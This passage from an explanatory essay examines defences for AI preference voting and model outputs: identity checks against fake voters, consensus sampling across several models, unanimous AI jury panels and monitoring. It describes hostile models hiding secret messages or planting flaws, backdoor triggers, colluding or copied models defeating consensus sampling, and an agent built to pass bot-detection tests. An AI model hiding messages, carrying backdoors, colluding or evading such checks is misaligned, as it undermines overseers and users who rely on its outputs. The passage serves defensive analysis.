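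Other methods avoid documents and scans. At a "pseudonym party", people gather in many places at the same time to collect one token each, since nobody can be in two places at once. Some networks rely on vouching, as Tournesol does, and others set puzzles that everyone must solve within the same two minutes. Parties are inconvenient, and AI models may learn to solve the puzzles.

Every method makes errors, and those of an iris or face scanner become more common as the system grows, because it has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. With 10 million people enrolled, a scanner that confuses two strangers once in a billion comparisons would wrongly reject about 1% of newcomers. Document checks exclude people who have no passport or don't want to show one. A database of scans or documents can also leak, and people who fear surveillance may stay away.

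A credential also doesn't stop its owner from selling it or voting as instructed. But an attacker who needs credentials has to pay real people, which presumably costs much more than 26 cents per vote and leaves more witnesses. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* notes that most research platforms still ask for very little evidence that a participant is human, so even modest checks could raise an attacker's costs.

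With fewer fakes, a safe rule can pass more of the changes that most genuine voters want. Suppose there are 25 fakes per 100 genuine voters, a Sybil share of 20%. The lowest safe threshold for a change is 60%, so a change that 55% of genuine voters want fails even if every fake abstains. An identity check that removes 90% of the fakes and 5% of genuine voters leaves 2.5 fakes and 95 genuine voters. The Sybil share drops to 2.6% and the safe threshold to 51.3%. If the check excludes supporters and opponents at the same rate, the change receives 53.6% of the vote and passes, even if all the remaining fakes oppose it.

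The result depends on whom the check excludes. If all five excluded voters had supported the change, support would have exactly equalled the threshold and the change would have failed. A developer should therefore compare the people who fail a check with those who pass it, for example by inviting a sample of them to vote in person. Safety and liveness are both possible when the Sybil share is below one third, and in that range every reduction in fakes lowers the threshold. Above one third, an identity check may be the only way to get both.

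### Consensus sampling across AI models

Some harms are hard to put to a vote because nobody can see them. A model might hide a secret message in ordinary text or plant a flaw in a program, and no inspection of the output can reliably find either. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose combining several models so that a few hostile ones have little influence. Their method uses the probability that each model assigns to an answer. With k models, of which the developer believes at least s are safe, it works as follows:

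1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models would have given that answer.
3. Accept the answer with probability (average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).
4. If the answer fails, start again, up to R times. If every attempt fails, give no answer.

With three models and s = 2, a hostile model might give a harmful answer with probability 0.9 while each safe model gives it with probability 0.0001. The average of the two lowest probabilities is 0.0001 and the average of all three is 0.3, so the method accepts the answer with probability 0.0001/0.3, or about once in 3,000 times. If the models give a harmless answer with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05, the method accepts it 68% of the time.

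Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, whatever the others do. The developer doesn't need to know which models are safe or to define what counts as harmful. The chance of giving no answer is

(1 − Z)^R

where Z is the sum, over all possible answers, of the average of the s lowest probabilities. A larger R means fewer refusals and a weaker safety guarantee. If two of the three models are safe and their answers overlap by at least 20%, the method refuses at most 0.9^R of the time, which is 35% for R = 10 and 0.5% for R = 50. If each safe model gives a harmful answer once in a billion prompts, the bound at R = 50 is one in 20 million. Over a billion prompts that still allows up to 50 harmful answers.

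The guarantee depends on having enough safe models, and copies can defeat it. If two of the three models in the example are copies of the hostile one, the method accepts the harmful answer 75% of the time. The developer could set s to 1, so that one safe model keeps the risk low, but then a single hostile model can force a refusal every time. Combining models also doesn't protect against a weakness they share. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, such as the secret trigger word in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, than against prompts that break the safeguards of many models at once. But if the same fake labelers had supplied data for all three models, they could have planted the backdoor in each.

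Refusals may be very common in practice, because two good models rarely phrase a long answer alike. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tested the method, and a variant that always answers, in simulations based on small Qwen models. The last column follows from the other two.

| Method | No answer | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, fewer than half unsafe | 71.8% | 20.4% | 7.8% |
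| Consensus sampling, unsafe models collude | 83.0% | 1.5% | 15.6% |
| Variant, fewer than half unsafe | 0% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Variant, unsafe models collude | 0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The paper reports that the variant is far safer, but the paper's "safe rate" counts a refusal as a failure. The variant returns an unsafe model's answer about twice as often as the original method. It is the better choice only if users need an answer badly enough to accept more answers from unsafe models. The table doesn't measure actual harm, because an unsafe model's answer may be harmless.

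Simpler panels can refuse too, by answering only when all the judges agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested this with four models from different families on questions with known answers. On OlympiadBench, a mathematics benchmark, the panel was right 73% of the time when it answered every problem. Requiring unanimity raised accuracy to 92.5% on the problems it answered, but it answered only 53% of them. On two harder sets of general and scientific questions, even unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time, because the models made the same mistakes.

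A developer may be able to catch some of these shared mistakes by presenting the judges with evidence against the answer they agreed on. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested this on panels of medical AI models. Wrong answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3–5.5% for correct ones. Most wrong answers didn't change, so such a test can lower the risk but can't replace independent judges.

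### Robust rules everywhere, or ordinary rules with monitoring

Some developers may prefer robust rules for every vote because accounts are cheap, attackers can disguise them, and a developer can't know in advance which question someone will target. Routine tests may also miss the damage, as in the secret-word experiment, so nothing would prompt the developer to change the rule.

The best argument against a robust rule is that its drawbacks apply every time it is used, while attacks happen only some of the time and may take a form the rule doesn't guard against. Choosing the lottery for an 80–20 question lowers welfare by 0.12 whenever nobody attacks. A median discards strong minority preferences, and neither a median nor a supermajority would have stopped the secret-word attack. Where recruitment is careful and few respondents look fake, the developer may accept these losses for years without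 preventing an attack.

The alternative is to keep an ordinary rule, watch for suspicious accounts and recount without them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, asked participants how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After they removed everyone who had failed a test, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. If a developer catches half of all attacks and removes the fakes before training, the lottery beats majority rule on an 80–20 question only when the chance of an attempted attack exceeds 57%, compared with 29% without monitoring. This calculation ignores the cost of monitoring and the genuine votes it discards. Chatbot Arena's filters also discard genuine votes.

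Monitoring is most effective against attackers who don't know how it works. Zhang and colleagues studied only one agent whose designer knew the tests, and it passed all four that the designer tried to beat. They recommend changing the tests regularly and having outsiders audit the platforms. A developer also has to find the fake voters before releasing a model, because recounting the votes afterwards doesn't undo what the model has already told people.

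A developer who keeps the individual votes can run both kinds of rule on the same data. If the same answer has the highest mean and the highest median score, the robust rule loses nothing on that question, and a small attack probably hasn't changed the result. If the two disagree, either fake voters have moved the mean or a minority of real voters feels strongly. The developer can then check the identities of only that question's voters, which takes much less work than checking everyone.
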